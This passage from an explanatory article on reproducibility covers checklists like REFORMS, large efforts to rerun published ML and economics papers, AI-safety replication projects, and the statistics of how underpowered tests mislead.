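The REFORMS checklist covers much of this procedure. Nineteen researchers from several fields agreed on its 32 items, which include the sample size, how the authors chose the model, whether the baselines are appropriate, how they kept test data out of training and how they calculated uncertainty. The first version dates from 2023, and *Science has an AI problem. This group says they can fix it* (Lyon, 2024) announced the recommendations in May 2024. The items listed here do not include repeated seeds, control tasks or reverse-direction tests, so the aftershock network, the probes and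 the stock-return network might all have met them.

Outsiders now rerun published work more often, and they often find the materials inadequate. In their 2025 study of highly cited AI papers, Gundersen and colleagues allowed up to 40 hours for each paper and found that poorly described data did more harm than poorly documented code. In July 2026 a company called SAI tried to rerun all 168 papers chosen for talks at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. It completed 105, as the Chinese site 虎嗅网 reported in *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026). More than 40% of the claims were reproduced in only 34 of those papers, and more than 80% in eight. Many of the failures came from missing files, broken software or incomplete instructions, which left the claims unconfirmed but did not show that they were false. The median cost per paper was about $8,900.

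AI could reduce the work these checks take. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, had a language model rerun the published materials of 4,452 economics articles. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of them, though some discrepancies concern only an appendix. Hughes (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, describes an agent trained to replicate papers that did better on new replication tasks than the general models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

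In AI safety, Second Look Research ran a fellowship in the summer of 2026 to repeat influential experiments. Its fellows encountered code that was incomplete or not public, and settings that differed from those in the paper. Once they have a working version, repeating an experiment on a newly released model costs up to about $5,000, and each new model is a fresh test of the original claim. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, a plan for such replications, recommends rebuilding an experiment from its written description before looking for weak baselines or undocumented limits. It also warns that a replication is as open to doubt as the original, since the replicator may have made the mistake.

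### "Not shown" and "absent"

Strict checks also reject real signals. Suppose one in ten networks like the analyst's has a true accuracy of 60% and the other nine do no better than chance. Out of 100 such networks, a test of 40 months passes about three of the ten good ones and four of the ninety useless ones. A pass therefore raises the chance that a network is good from 10% to about 47%. A fail lowers it only to 7%, so it is weak evidence against the network. With 153 test months, a fail would lower it to about 2%.

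Transparent Replications, a project that repeats psychology studies, attributes one of its failed replications to low statistical power and does not count that failure as meaningful evidence against the original finding.

The analyst's result belongs in the same category. The announced 70% was wrong because it came from a lucky run, but a lead of 5 points, with an interval from −11 to +21, is compatible with both a useless network and a very profitable one. A looser standard would catch more good networks but also raise more false alarms, and only more independent months can improve both. If the pass mark were lowered from 26 correct months out of 40 to 25, a network with a true accuracy of 60% would pass 44% of the time instead of 32%, and a coin would pass 7.7% of the time instead of 4.0%.
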